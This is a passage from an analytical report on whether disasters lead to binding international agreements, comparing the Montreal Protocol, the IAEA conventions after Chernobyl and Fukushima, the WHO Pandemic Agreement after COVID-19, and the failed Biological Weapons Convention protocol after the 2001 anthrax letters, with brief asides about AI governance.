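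The shock therefore explains the later tightening better than it explains the first agreement. The Vienna Convention came before the hole was public, and the protocol followed a timetable set in Vienna. The hole may have deepened the 1987 cuts, but nobody has shown by how much. After March 1988, companies and governments accepted a ban that most of the industry had recently called unrealistic, and several cited the new findings as a reason.

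Even then, the discovery of the hole had less effect than the explanation for it, which took almost three more years. While nobody knew the cause, Benedick's team thought the hole too risky to use as an argument. Once scientists had tied it to particular chemicals, governments knew what to ban. (Whether a scientific finding about AI could do the same comes up in a later section.)

### A modest treaty that governments could tighten

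The changes agreed in London were possible partly because the negotiators in Montreal had planned for revisions. Under the protocol, expert panels regularly review the science and the available technology. The parties can then speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without each having to ratify a new agreement. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which does need ratification. This design let reluctant governments accept a limited commitment in 1987 and gave supporters of a ban a way to ask for more as the evidence improved.

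The protocol's list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

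A modest first treaty does not always lead to a stronger one. The 1963 test ban was also partial, but the comprehensive ban its supporters wanted has still not taken effect. One likely reason the Montreal Protocol went further is that each cut in CFCs created business for companies selling substitutes, which gave those companies an interest in further cuts. The test ban gave the weapons laboratories no such interest, and with most of the fallout gone, the public had less reason to press for a comprehensive ban.

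## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Civilian nuclear power allows a cleaner comparison than the ozone layer does, because its three famous accidents all happened under one international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States and voluntary guidance elsewhere. Chernobyl in April 1986 led to two binding conventions within five months. Fukushima in 2011 led to a non-binding action plan.

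After Chernobyl, the worst of the three accidents, governments accepted conventions that required little of them, and much of the text already existed. They turned down rules that would have done more to prevent another accident, so Chernobyl is weak evidence that a bigger disaster brings a stronger response.

### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

The Three Mile Island accident wrecked a two-billion-dollar plant, as Fischer recounts in *L'AIEA*. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other countries could also learn from the accident, but they had no grounds for complaint because very little radioactivity escaped.

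The IAEA responded with voluntary programmes. In 1982 it created teams of experienced plant managers to review safety when the host government invited them, and in 1983 it started a system for sharing incident reports. The teams' advice was confidential and not binding. The teams had completed seven reviews by the end of 1985, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a study by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress.

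The agency also published guidelines on emergency assistance in January 1984 and on the notification of accidents a year later. Both came after Three Mile Island but are only loosely connected to it. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) trace the work to a group of experts that met in 1982, and do not mention the accident. The idea also predates the accident. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* dates the agency's plan for emergency help to 1959 and its model agreements to 1967. European neighbours had been signing agreements on notification and mutual help since 1977.

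From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried and failed to persuade other governments to negotiate a global convention on emergency response. Some were content with guidelines, and many thought a convention would intrude on national matters such as safety regulation. *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, by the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh Phuong, describes a common attitude that the agency's guidance was good to have but that probably nobody would ever need it, and the guidance tended to end up on dusty shelves.

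Wilkinson and colleagues write in their Chatham House paper that Chernobyl forced governments to adopt binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The GAO describes the obstacle differently, saying that governments did not want outsiders involved in their nuclear industries and saw little need for a treaty.

### From Forsmark to Vienna

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with important safety systems switched off. The reactor's power surged, explosions destroyed it, and the burning core sent radioactive material high into the air. The Soviet government said nothing in public. On 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected radiation that had not come from their own reactors. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Moscow admitted there had been an accident. By then the fallout had reached much of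 Europe.

The Soviet Union also needed help. About four days after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet employees of the IAEA privately asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that could be sprayed on the ground to hold down radioactive material. The Americans gave them a company's address.

The Soviet government soon changed its public position. In a televised speech on 14 May, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international early warning system, and the IAEA's *Information Circulars* include a letter from him dated 20 June. Western leaders were also calling for a notification agreement. Collins and colleagues report that on 21 May the agency's board asked for drafts of two conventions and told the drafters to take its existing guidelines into account.

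Government experts worked on the texts in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) lists 62 participating states. The hardest question was whether countries would have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Iran's expert wanted the reporting requirement to cover weapons and weapon tests, but the United States opposed this.

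The American expert told the final session that until the previous day his instructions had been to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. He now accepted an article saying that states "may" report accidents the convention did not otherwise cover. He mentioned world opinion and said it would be irresponsible not to compromise. The minutes are unusually direct evidence that public pressure after a disaster changed a government's instructions, although the concession was small because the new article imposed no obligations.

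Soviet scientists gave their full account of the accident in Vienna on 25 August, ten days after the experts had finished drafting the conventions. Governments could agree on the conventions before hearing it because their complaint was that Moscow had not warned its neighbours, and they could judge that without knowing why the reactor had exploded. A rule on reactor design would have depended much more on the cause.

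The IAEA's members adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention took effect on 27 October, but that required the consent of only three states, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

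### What the conventions require

Under the notification convention, a country must report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. It must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, and then give them any information it has that could help limit the damage.

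Nearly all of this was in the 1985 guidelines. They used the same test for a reportable event, including the phrase about radiological safety significance, and listed much the same information, from the weather to the protective measures taken. They also recommended contact points available day and night. The negotiators made these provisions binding, gave the IAEA the job of passing on warnings, and extended the coverage to reactors on ships and power sources in space. The negotiators left out most of the guidelines' advice on joint emergency planning and exercises.

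They also kept the guidelines' main weakness by letting the country where the accident happens judge whether the release could matter abroad. France and Italy warned that this might allow the same delay again. Italy, Austria and Switzerland had proposed a simpler trigger, under which a country would also have to report any release that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. This rule would have required the Soviet Union to give a warning by 27 April, when it began evacuating the town next to Chernobyl, a day before the alarm at Forsmark.

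The United States argued against a more precise threshold because a numerical limit would require instant calculations from poor data. That is a fair objection to a numerical limit, but not to the Italian, Austrian and Swiss proposal, since a government needs no calculations to know whether it has ordered an evacuation.

Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to realise how large the accident was and that contamination would spread beyond Soviet territory. He could have given the same excuse under the new convention. When reporters asked what difference the convention would have made, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". He was probably right, because breaking a treaty does a government more diplomatic damage than ignoring guidelines. But the Soviet Union didn't follow the guidelines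 even though it had taken part in the meetings that produced them.

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires even less. States must tell the agency which experts, equipment and materials they could provide. They must also answer promptly when another country asks for help, but each state decides whether it can help and on what terms.

Neither convention regulates how reactors are built or run, or requires anyone to pay for damage abroad. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation.

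### The safety rules that governments refused

Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards, with inspections to check compliance. In November 1986, the IAEA brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries to consider this and other measures. The experts concluded that mandatory international rules were not necessary.

The IAEA had been publishing safety standards since the 1970s, but in a 1983 survey only nine countries said they had officially endorsed them or used them as a regulatory requirement, and three of the nine had no nuclear power plants. The American ambassador to the IAEA said that standards and inspections were "jealously guarded national prerogatives" in most countries. American officials also argued that binding standards would be only as strict as the least demanding countries would accept, and that inspecting nearly 400 reactors of many different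 designs would be expensive. IAEA officials replied that the cost would be a small fraction of what countries spent on building and running the reactors. Blix thought it might be feasible to turn some standards into binding minimum rules, but nobody made a specific proposal.

Governments adopted a binding treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. By then the collapse of the Soviet bloc had also drawn attention to ageing Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe, so Chernobyl was not the only cause. The convention requires each party to have a regulator, review the safety of its civilian nuclear power plants and report regularly to the other parties, who question each other at review meetings. Its preamble says it commits states to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. It provides for no international inspectors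 and no penalties.

Fukushima was a test of whether another disaster would strengthen these rules. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan rated the accident at the highest level of the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, although Fukushima released much less radioactivity. Most of the airborne radioactivity blew out over the Pacific.

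Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, suggested that the agency review a random sample of the world's reactors. The action plan that governments approved in September 2011 only encouraged them to invite reviewers. In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and to pursue the same goal when upgrading existing ones.

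The United States and Russia were among the amendment's opponents. Upgrading old reactors can be expensive, and American officials also argued that ratification would take years and might leave countries bound by different versions of the convention. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference in Vienna dropped the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

### Why severity is not enough

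| Proposal | Latest major accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on emergency response, 1981–84 | Three Mile Island | voluntary guidelines |
| Conventions on notification and assistance, 1986 | Chernobyl | binding within months |
| Mandatory reactor standards and inspections, 1986 | Chernobyl | not adopted |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Chernobyl | binding, without detailed standards |
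| Random safety reviews, 2011 | Fukushima | voluntary reviews |
| Amendment on reactor design, 2013–15 | Fukushima | non-binding declaration |

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments considered both early warning and safety standards at the same agency, but accepted only early warning. The accident's severity alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. Governments would hardly have needed more deaths to see that reactor safety mattered. But the standards would have cost more than early warning and given outsiders a say in how countries ran their plants.

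Severity also explains the outcomes of the three accidents less well than it first appears. Chernobyl had killed 31 people by September 1986, all of them plant workers and firefighters in the Soviet Union. Radiation from the other two accidents killed fewer people, but the bombing of Hiroshima killed vastly more than Chernobyl and produced no agreement. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island and Fukushima in spreading more contamination over other countries. Those countries had a grievance, and the Soviet Union could not claim that the accident was a domestic matter.

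The modest demands of the two conventions, rather than harm across borders, explain why the standards failed in 1986. The conventions also suited countries that wanted to keep building reactors. The Los Angeles Times reported that many delegations hoped the agreements would restore public confidence in nuclear energy. Governments with nuclear programmes had a commercial reason to support early warning, much as DuPont had with limits on CFCs, but few of them had much to gain from compulsory inspections.

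The IAEA and its guidelines explain why the talks moved so quickly. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, so nobody had to create a forum or decide who could host the talks, and the drafters began with texts that experts from both blocs had worked on. (A later section covers proposals for ready-made AI treaty texts.) But a forum and a draft are not enough either. The forum existed in 1981, and the guidelines sat unused before Chernobyl. After Fukushima, Switzerland had a treaty in force, an amendment procedure and a short text to propose, but its proposal still failed.

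Fukushima is an imperfect comparison because governments had already adopted the easiest reform, a duty to warn, leaving only the proposals that had failed in 1986. If an accident in 2011 had spread contamination across Europe as Chernobyl did, governments might have adopted the Swiss amendment, or they might have settled for another set of assurances, since American objections to binding safety rules had changed little in 25 years.

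Chernobyl is still better evidence that a disaster can lead to a treaty than the test ban or the Montreal Protocol. In the early 1980s, the United States could not get other governments to negotiate a convention on emergency response. A few months after the accident, they had adopted one at the same agency, using guidelines that already existed. The accident may not be the only cause, because Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and was more open to such cooperation than his predecessors. But the GAO says the accident changed the widespread view that a convention would intrude on national affairs, and the timing is consistent with that.

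It is less clear that countries needed a disaster before they would agree to give early warning of nuclear accidents. European neighbours had been agreeing to warn each other since 1977, and more of these agreements might eventually have covered much of the continent. Soviet participation is the most doubtful, since the Soviet Union signed a notification agreement with Finland in January 1987, nine months after Chernobyl.

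## COVID-19 and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 is the largest recent disaster on which to test the claim that a shock leads to binding international rules. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, whose victims mostly belonged to a country with no seat in the talks that followed, COVID-19 killed people in nearly every country, including those whose consent a strong treaty would need. In May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty in response, the Pandemic Agreement. But in December 2026, seven years after the outbreak began, no country could yet sign it because governments had not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

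The usual measure of the toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. It includes people who died without a test or because hospitals were full. In 2022, WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. A study in *The Lancet* estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. Many countries do not register every death, so researchers fill the gaps with models, and governments can dispute the results. India rejected WHO's estimate of 4.7 million deaths there, which was about ten times its official count.

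### From the leaders' call to an unfinished annex

In March 2021, more than twenty national leaders joined the head of WHO in publicly calling for a pandemic treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign the call. That December, WHO's members set up a body to negotiate the treaty, with a deadline of May 2024. So the Pandemic Agreement, unlike the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, clearly owes its start to the disaster. A forum also already existed, since WHO's assembly can adopt treaties, although it had done so only once before, for tobacco control in 2003. But governments had no draft, and the negotiators missed their deadline.

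The negotiators got another year and agreed on a text in April 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a bulletin from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes a final session of more than 24 hours in which the last open question was whether companies should have to share their technology. On 19 May a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

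Governments reached the agreement partly by postponing the hardest question. When the World Health Assembly adopted the agreement, it told a new working group to draft the annex for the following year's assembly and put off signature until the annex was adopted (WHO, 2025). The group had no finished text by May 2026, so the assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). Negotiators thought an early finish unlikely, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

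Smaller outbreaks did not speed up the negotiations. WHO's director-general told the 2026 assembly that recent outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola showed how badly the world needed the annex, but the assembly then gave the negotiators another year, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the World Health Assembly*. That autumn, heads of state and government used a UN General Assembly declaration to call for the talks to be concluded, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

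On 13 November the ninth round ended with what the negotiators called significant progress, but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027. Even if governments adopt the annex in May, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect. As of December 2026, no country had ratified it, so it was not yet binding.

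### What governments would have to do

Most of the duties in the agreement are loose. Each party "shall" make plans to prevent outbreaks and watch for new ones, but this duty is subject to its own law, resources and "national circumstances". The parties can later issue non-binding guidelines on prevention. Third World Network, an advocacy group whose positions are close to those of developing countries, objects that poorer countries have no assurance of extra money for this work.

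Governments also kept control of their medical supplies. In a pandemic, a party must "consider" setting aside some of the vaccines, tests and treatments it buys for countries that cannot get enough. It "should" avoid stockpiling much more than it expects to need ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The agreement gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination, as even Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, acknowledges in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

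In April 2025, negotiators argued late into the night over technology transfer, in which a company shares the know-how to make its product. Countries with large drug industries insisted that it be voluntary. Negotiators compromised by requiring any transfer to be "mutually agreed", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Germany tried and failed to add the word "voluntary", which might have stopped governments from using existing law to compel transfers, according to Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025). But a footnote in the agreement defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken", so Germany got much of what it wanted. The same footnote preserves countries' rights under other treaties, so they may still have some legal means to compel transfers.

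Earlier drafts contained stronger commitments. Under the first full draft, from February 2023, countries would have supported temporary waivers of patents and other intellectual property during a pandemic. The final text requires them to cooperate, "as appropriate", on temporary measures they have already agreed to elsewhere. Another draft had a separate article on monitoring and reviewing countries' preparedness. In the final text, each country monitors its own preparedness, with help from WHO if the country requests it.

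The firmest commitment is a share of production. Companies that join the scheme would sign binding contracts to give WHO rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make against the disease. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. The 20 per cent figure was already in the 2023 draft, so poorer countries kept some of what they had asked for. But governments did not decide which companies would take part or what their contracts would contain, and left both to be settled in the annex.

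### Samples in return for vaccines

The annex is meant to set the terms of a trade. A country where a new disease appears sends samples or genetic sequences abroad so that companies can start work on tests and vaccines, and in return it wants a guaranteed share of what they make. But a company may need only the sequence to design a vaccine, and once the sequence is public, the country that shared it has little left to bargain with. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in 1946 over who should give up an advantage first.

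This quarrel is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding its samples of H5N1 bird flu from WHO, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which vaccine makers sign contracts promising WHO some of their output. H5N1 had killed only a few hundred people by then. The 2009 swine flu pandemic added to the pressure, but Indonesia's refusal probably did more than the number of deaths to get the companies to negotiate.

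COVID-19 raised the stakes for both sides, but the lessons they drew from it did not make a compromise easier. Poorer countries had watched richer ones buy up the early vaccines, and they trusted voluntary sharing less as a result. Richer governments had presumably learned how useful it was to have vaccine makers at home and to sign contracts early.

Developing countries want users to accept a binding contract when they get access to a pathogen or its sequence. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, a report for Third World Network, quote Namibia's warning against a text in which countries "shall" share pathogens while the benefits are only "options". The African Group argued that delaying the contracts until companies had patented products would be "procrastination". More than 80 states had already submitted draft contracts of this kind in December 2025, according to Buder.

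The EU and other industrialised countries replied that requiring full contracts from the first stage of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. Some developed countries want to let people read the sequences anonymously, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July.

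Both worries are reasonable. If nobody knows who downloaded a sequence, it is hard to make that person's employer hand over vaccines two years later. But speed matters most when a virus is new, and some researchers will start late or not at all if they have to sign a contract before they can look at it.

In July 2026 the two sides proposed rival systems. Under the African Group's "federated" model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would get access through a network of national and regional institutions. Under the EU's "hybrid" model, existing laboratories and databases would keep operating under common rules, and users could get access in several ways. Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and an identifier that stays attached to a sample and to any sequence made from it. The models differ on whether users must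 register and whether they can download raw data.

This overlap makes an agreement look possible. But in September the negotiators were still working on basic terms, including the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *WHO* that several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

### The quicker route and the American exit

Governments were able to make some changes faster by amending the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The current version of the rules dates from 2005. WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, days after the treaty talks missed their deadline. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

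Procedure partly explains the speed of the amendments. An amendment to the regulations binds every party that does not object in time, even one that is indifferent or distracted, whereas the Pandemic Agreement will bind only the countries that ratify it. The amendments were also easier to accept. They created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", along with a committee to oversee the regulations and a mechanism to help countries find money, but they did not promise anyone a fixed share of vaccines.

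Under President Biden, the United States proposed changes to the regulations in 2022 and took part in the negotiations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and stop negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement. That July his administration rejected the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty, though WHO's recommendations under the regulations are not binding. Rebel News reports that, according to the United States, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

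By official counts, COVID-19 killed more people in the United States than in any other country, over a million in all. The US position still depended on who was president, which suggests that harm to a powerful state is not enough to win its consent. Trump first tried to leave WHO in 2020, accusing it of deferring to China, so the pandemic gave him a reason to reject the organisation that other governments wanted to strengthen.

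The American exit does not explain the deadlock. The negotiators missed their first deadline eight months before Trump's order, and the 2026 dispute was mainly between developing countries and Europe. The exit could make the annex less valuable, however, because several of the largest vaccine makers are American and may not join.

### Whether COVID-19 was the wrong kind of disaster

A defender of the disaster theory could argue that COVID-19 was too slow and too widespread to work as a shock. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives this argument some support. It tests the pandemic against the definition of a focusing event developed by Birkland, who was one of the colleagues. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, because American officials had weeks of notice before the virus was spreading in the United States. The harm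 was global rather than concentrated in one place. Officials also knew of the danger before the public did, although the evidence for this is thinner. *The New York Times* reported the outbreak on 6 January 2020, within days of the first American emergency measures, but wide coverage came only in February and March.

DeLeo and colleagues also measured attention by counting quarterly mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu in the Congressional Record and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of *New York Times* stories, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They related these counts to worldwide case numbers. They estimated that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with almost 70 per cent more mentions in Congress and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories.

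These percentages are probably too low. They match the raw coefficients in the study's table, but a standard model of this type works on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the same coefficients imply about twice as many mentions in Congress and about thirty times as many stories.

Despite the attention to COVID-19, none of the eleven laws Congress passed in response between March and August 2020 was meant to prevent another pandemic. They included a relief package worth two trillion dollars, and nearly all were about money, testing or flexibility in existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that a crisis which builds quickly and then lasts for months or years can open several policy windows, but that governments use them to relieve immediate suffering. Their study covered only the United States and had only nine months of pandemic data. They expected broader reforms once the crisis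 eased, and Congress did pass some preparedness measures in December 2022.

Something similar may have happened to the treaty. Governments launched the talks mid-pandemic, while their health ministries were busy responding to it. WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, a year before the first deadline, and the hardest bargaining came after that.

Still, the definition is not enough to defend the claim that a big enough disaster produces a treaty. COVID-19 drew the attention expected of a focusing event and led governments to negotiate, but the talks stalled over who would receive vaccines and on what terms. Governments would have had the same dispute after a more sudden pandemic.

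### A disaster without an agreed cause

Governments have never agreed on where the virus came from. Many scientists think it passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at a laboratory there. A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data it asked for. American intelligence agencies also disagree. The CIA said with low confidence in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely.

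Governments might want limits on the trade in live wild animals if the virus came from a market, or limits on risky experiments, with inspections to check them, if it came from a laboratory. The agreement covers both possibilities, but weakly. Countries would have to take steps to reduce the risk of infections passing from animals to people, while protecting livelihoods and food supplies. They would also have to manage laboratory risks through "biosafety and biosecurity training and practices". The agreement does not provide for outside inspectors to check whether countries meet either duty.

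The Option Space lists five conditions that help a shock lead to an agreement: clear attribution, existing institutions, harm across borders, aligned political interests and ready-to-use solutions. Scientists eventually established what caused the ozone hole, but a government that wanted strict laboratory rules in response to COVID-19 could not point to an accepted finding that a laboratory was to blame.

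But the dispute over the annex would be much the same wherever the virus came from, because it is about who gets vaccines in the next pandemic. The unsettled origin probably did more harm by souring relations. American accusations against China and WHO, and China's refusal to share data, gave both governments less reason to trust a system that depends on countries reporting outbreaks honestly.

### SARS and the rules of 2005

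SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, infected more than 8,000 people and killed over 770, by DeLeo and colleagues' count. WHO's estimate of excess deaths from the first two years of COVID-19 is nearly 20,000 times the SARS death toll. But governments adopted binding rules about two years after SARS spread around the world in 2003, and those rules have been in force since 2007.

| | After SARS: 2005 regulations | After COVID-19: amended regulations | After COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement |
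|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1995 | 2022 | December 2021 |
| Adopted | May 2005 | June 2024 | May 2025 |
| Who is bound | all members that do not object | all parties that do not object | only countries that ratify |
| Took effect | June 2007 | September 2025 for most | not yet open for signature |

WHO's members asked for a revision of its health regulations in 1995, seven years before SARS, because the existing ones covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Progress was slow until SARS gave them a reason to finish. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government told WHO little for months, and by the spring of 2003 travellers had carried the disease to Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto. In April, China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began to report cases more openly. Two years later it accepted the new regulations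 along with WHO's other members. This is a fairly clear case of a government changing its behaviour after a shock, although by 2005 bird flu had also begun killing people in Asia.

Under the 2005 regulations, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports without waiting for a government to notify it.

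SARS resembles Chernobyl because in both cases a government kept quiet while harm crossed its borders, and the remedy was a duty to warn that placed little burden on states. COVID-19 looks more like Fukushima, because that duty was already in force. DeLeo and colleagues class SARS as a typical focusing event because cases rose sharply and the outbreak was soon over, but they did not study whether it changed policy. That pattern may have helped the negotiators of the 2005 regulations, and their modest demands probably helped too, since the regulations did not require any company to give away vaccines.

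## The 2001 anthrax letters and the 2017 cyberattacks

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, a deadly bacterium, to American journalists and senators. In May and June 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks disrupted hospitals, ports and factories in many countries. Governments were already discussing rules for each technology when the attacks happened, but the attacks did not lead them to accept a binding limit on their own conduct.

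These cases resemble AI more closely than reactors or CFCs do. Biology and software have far more civilian uses than military ones. A government can hide weapons work in an ordinary laboratory or office, and inspectors looking for it may also see commercial or military secrets. The anthrax letters are a particularly hard case for the disaster theory because they harmed the country that had just stopped the talks, when a full draft was ready.

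### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no means of checking that its members comply. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide these checks. By 2001 they had a 343-page text full of disputed passages, which their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, condensed into a 218-page compromise.

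Under Tóth's text, countries would have declared certain facilities, including some that researched protection against biological weapons. Inspectors would have regularly visited a sample of the declared sites.

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol on biological weapons and said that no changes could save it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) makes its best argument by comparing biological weapons with chemical weapons. The ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants that inspectors can recognise. A treaty can therefore require countries to declare all of these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens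 of thousands. He argued that the protocol would have covered an almost random selection of sites and sent inspectors to a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

He also said that visits could expose company secrets and American biodefence work, which was the most extensive of any country in the talks. Stricter inspections would have increased this risk and, in his view, still failed to produce reliable information.

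An official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* said the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said the administration would have "embraced" it.

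Some of the other support may have involved little commitment. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had earlier resisted using Tóth's compromise as the basis for the talks. Rissanen (2002) noted in *Left in Limbo* that they were among the countries keenest to resume once Washington had killed the protocol. Some specialists thought the talks would have reached an impasse anyway.

### Five deaths and a suspended conference

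The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Justice Department. The Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy reports that at least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics.

Diplomats were slow to react. On 1 November, Rissanen described the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee as "largely unaffected" by the growing number of anthrax cases (*Preparations for Review Conference Intensify, US Lobbies Its Proposals*, 2001). The mood had changed when the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference eighteen days later. Tóth, who presided, said every country that spoke in the general debate thought the attacks of 11 September and the letters had "redefined the issue" (UN News, *Anthrax attacks on US redefine UN-hosted talks on bio-weapons treaty*, 2001).

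Governments mostly took the letters as support for what they already wanted. Countries as different as Iran and the members of the European Union said the letters showed the need for a stronger convention. Washington concluded that it needed something other than the protocol. *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons* (Bush, 2001) contains seven proposals, starting with national criminal laws, and does not mention the protocol.

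John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the conference that the protocol would not have stopped bioterrorism by groups such as al Qaeda. In the same speech, published as *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (Bolton, 2001), he said American biodefence would grow because of the letters. This growth made the protocol less attractive, since concern about biodefence secrets had been one of the objections to it in July.

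Bolton had a point about terrorism, because the protocol's inspectors would have visited declared sites to check whether a government was cheating. They would have had little chance of catching one person with access to a pathogen. Tóth recalled that the discovery of Iraq's chemical weapons around the Gulf War had given new energy to work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993. Inspectors could look for a state arsenal like Iraq's, but the protocol was poorly suited to preventing attacks like the anthrax letters.

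Nobody at the conference knew who had sent the anthrax letters. In 2010, American investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army medical researcher, was solely responsible. He had died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If investigators had suspected an army scientist in November 2001, other governments might have pressed harder for outside checks on biodefence laboratories, but Washington might equally have treated the matter as a crime for its own police to handle.

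By the last day of the conference, 7 December, delegates had largely agreed on several measures for a final declaration, including support for disease surveillance, national criminal laws and a code of conduct for scientists. Less than two hours before the scheduled end, the United States proposed closing down the group that had negotiated the protocol. No other country wanted this, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year to avoid outright failure.

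A State Department official gave Brugger a different account in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The official said the real obstacle to a declaration was a dispute over how to describe countries that broke the convention, and that some governments used the American proposal as an excuse to blame Washington. Iran did lead the opposition to the American wording, but that dispute does not explain why Washington wanted to end the group's mandate. The same official also called the conference a "success" for the United States.

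Delegates returned in November 2002 and agreed to hold annual meetings, but made no progress towards a binding instrument, Frontline reported in *The American writ* (2003). The topics for those meetings all came from Bolton's proposals, according to the Acronym Institute.

### What governments did about anthrax instead

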